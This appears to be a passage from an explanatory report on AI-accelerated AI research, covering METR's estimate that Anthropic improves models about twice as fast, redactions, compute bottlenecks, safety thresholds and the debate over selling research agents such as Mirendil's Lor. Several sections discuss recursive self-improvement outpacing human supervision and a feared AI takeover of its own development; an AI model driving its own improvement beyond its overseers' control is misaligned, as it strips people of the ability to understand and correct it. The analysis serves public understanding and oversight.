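The most detailed public evidence on whether progress is speeding up comes from a study of Anthropic, where Mirendil's founders used to work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

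METR relied publicly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each model's score against its date and compared the slope of the line before and after October 2025. It estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as writing that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

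Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or a language model can grade. It is uncertain whether progress has sped up as much on messier work, which includes most of what a research director does.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but understood that AI could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

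#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed what it had seen but could not describe.

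Outsiders can roughly check the slope, but they can't see the evidence behind the 80% figure. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

#### A different explanation

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed a similar speedup at OpenAI in 2024, when its models began improving about twice as fast. This happened around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which they train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from the same training method a year later.

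This is a good objection, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted even though nobody credited the jump to AI agents, which were too weak in 2024. A lasting speed-up is therefore not by itself evidence of AI help. The theory would also fit another of METR's results, that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offered two other explanations for that gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

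METR agreed that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims that AI help explains most of the acceleration now, a year later. The evidence that could show which explanation is right was presumably redacted.

Better benchmarks would help, but they are getting harder to make. Models already score close to the maximum on Anthropic's existing ones, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the same difficulty with METR's tests of public models. Estimates based only on public models are also incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

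### Experiments need computing power too

The main objection to a runaway loop is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. If 1,000 chips are already busy with experiments, ten times as many ideas may only lengthen the queue.

How serious this is depends on how far one can replace the other. Good researchers save chips by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

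software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times the labour gives ten times the progress if chips also increase tenfold, but only 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress if they don't. In the earlier growth model, keeping chips fixed multiplies c by 0.55. The c/b of the accelerating case in the table falls from 2 to 1.1, so it only just accelerates. A loop with a c/b of 1.5 would fall to about 0.83 and slow down.

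The exponents are assumptions, and the data behind them are poor. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analyzed figures from four AI companies using two reasonable methods. Chips and researchers could easily substitute for each other under one method, but hardly at all under the other, which accounted for experiments growing along with the leading models.

#### How much faster researchers would have to work

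METR's result gives a new way to look at the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Models get better through more training compute and through better software. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
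2. Software progress needs labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling it with the same chips takes 3², or nine times, the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten for the present day. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. A tenfold boost is as if each person did ten days of work in one day, which is different from having ten times as many employees.

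That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research was already sceptical of a much smaller claim, and treated a true fourfold boost as a reason to expect powerful AI far sooner.

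Anthropic's progress doubled without a matching jump in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the strictest version of the objection, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless the number of chips grows faster too. Chips could still become the limit later, which Davidson has always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so nobody could discover them without very large training runs.

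Tadepalli disputes the premise because METR ruled out only the compute used for training, and companies also use chips for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up if labour and research compute grew by the same factor. AI's share would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

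If that is right, Davidson's argument is weaker, because the extra chips may have prevented the bottleneck. But an incentive to add chips doesn't prove that Anthropic added them in that proportion. Figures for its research compute over the past two years would largely settle this.

#### Mirendil's view of the limit

Mirendil expects that once agents do the engineering, judgment and ambition will become the limit on what people can build. That is plausible for many of its intended customers. Training in the alloy example cost only $240, so the materials group would run out of good questions or samples long before it ran out of chips.

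This is much less true of Mirendil itself. The company committed about half its seed money to Google's cloud before it had released a model, and it listed computing power, data and judgment as bottlenecks in training Mirendil-Base. Anyone trying to build a better general model will run into the same limit. A researcher with 100 chips can test some clever ideas, but can't find out whether they work at a scale that needs 10,000.

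### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

The company moved towards declaring this in stages:

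- **August 2026:** Its public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.
- **Early November:** A securities filing warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
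- **9 November:** The documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, gave Anthropic's uncertain judgement that this model had not met it.
- **10 November:** An amended filing announced that Anthropic had met it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains why the last two are compatible. The documentation was about one model. In the filing, Anthropic described the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and stated that it was not basing this on observations of current models. Anthropic was therefore making a forecast, not announcing that an existing model had doubled the pace by itself.

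METR thinks the warning could have come sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration. The report described a figure of 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but gave readers the wrong impression.

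### The dispute over giving everyone these tools

Many people who follow this evidence find it frightening. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz fears that AI could fully take over its own improvement within about a year, and thinks this would probably kill everyone if it happened that quickly. Davidson is less sure that progress would keep accelerating, but expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't, and thinks society could not cope.

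The worry is that new models will arrive faster than developers can learn to supervise them. If learning to supervise a generation takes a year and a new one arrives every six months, safety work falls further behind each time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in September, when he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

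Selling research agents to everyone could make this worse in two ways. First, more organisations could advance general AI, and some would be less careful than others. Second, a platform that needs only one researcher would make it easier for a developer to skip safety testing, because today the developer has to hire people who know how to train a large model, and some of them may object or leave.

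Anthropic blocked advanced AI research in Claude Fable 5 and redacted parts of METR's report. Both actions are consistent with these concerns, but they also protected Anthropic from competitors.

Mirendil and its investors take the other side. Bornstein and Aubakirova argue that the cost of training has concentrated talent and resources in a few big laboratories, whose lead keeps growing. They think there are far too many problems for a handful of companies to tackle, and that much of the necessary data and expertise is outside those companies. Hamid wants the people closest to a problem to have the tools to solve it. All three have money in Mirendil, but the concern about power is still reasonable. If AI research does speed itself up, a company that keeps the best tools to itself could increase its lead over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate it.

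Limiting the tools to the big laboratories would not stop the loop either, because, as Dina points out, those laboratories already run it in-house. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the company's plans for investors that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan, and that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A scientist could fairly ask why a company racing ahead with these tools should decide that nobody else may have them.

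The two sides often have different users in mind. The investors talk about drug discovery and materials, while the critics are thinking of someone training the next powerful general model. These projects require very different amounts of computing. The alloy group needed about 83 chip-hours, while the full Mirendil-Base budget would buy roughly 3.4 million, about 40,000 times as many. A platform could require a review only for large projects, which would preserve most of the scientific benefit.

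This would not catch everything. Lor can run on the customer's own machines, so a customer might split a large project into pieces or move the final run elsewhere. Also, some dangerous models are small. A model for designing harmful proteins might need no more chips than one for designing medicines, so a platform would have to check a project's purpose as well as its size.

Tadepalli favours a rule aimed at the laboratories. If chips for experiments explain much of the acceleration, regulators could slow it by restricting research compute, without having to decide who may use which agents. Such a rule would achieve less if compute turns out to be only a weak bottleneck.

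### Mirendil's safety commitments

As of early December 2026, Mirendil does not appear to have published a safety policy, a risk assessment of its models, or rules on who may use Lor and for what, though it may have internal ones. The founders have said that people can supervise recursive self-improvement safely, but they have not published a document explaining how they would do it or what would make them stop.

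Lor's user controls limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, but they do much less to protect against a customer with bad intentions, because that customer would choose the machines and give the orders. Lor's invitation-only access could be a safeguard if Mirendil checks applicants, but companies also use invitations just to keep a test small.

Mirendil says it aims to build a system that upgrades itself without human help, so it ought to publish more than it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that developers could report: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Mirendil has given a rough version of the first by reporting that agents wrote over 99% of the code for Mirendil-Base. For the second, it could report how often a person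 reviewed an agent's action before it took effect. Anthropic's own record on the third is mixed, since it dropped a planned METR check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety.

#### Laws and voluntary frameworks

Whether laws written for advanced AI apply to a developer mostly depends on how much computation it used. By the earlier estimate, the final training run for Mirendil-Base took between 2 × 10²⁴ and 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A model with ten times the active parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would take between 2 × 10²⁵ and 7.5 × 10²⁵. Mirendil-Base-XL could be about that size.

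| Rule | Threshold | Mirendil-Base and Fern | Base-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations, as a rough guide | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ operations | Probably not | Probably covered |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ operations | No | Probably not, unless it trains on much more text |

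The EU rules apply to any model offered in Europe, wherever its developer is based. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. A model that can only handle code might be too narrow to count as general-purpose, but Fern also follows instructions and answers questions. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

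California's law would matter more for a San Francisco company, but its threshold is ten times higher. Developers above that threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full safety framework, and Mirendil has not disclosed any revenue.

Computation is a poor measure of what Lor can do. A customer could use it with Claude or GPT to run hundreds of research agents, but the duties for those models would stay with Anthropic or OpenAI, which trained them. These thresholds do not cover a platform that coordinates other companies' models, even though such a platform could speed up AI research more than a model like Mirendil-Base would.

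Everything else is voluntary. Mirendil could follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how to meet the Act's requirements, or the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. It could also write its own policy with thresholds, as Anthropic did. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, Chan and Huamani report, so for now Mirendil can largely decide for itself.
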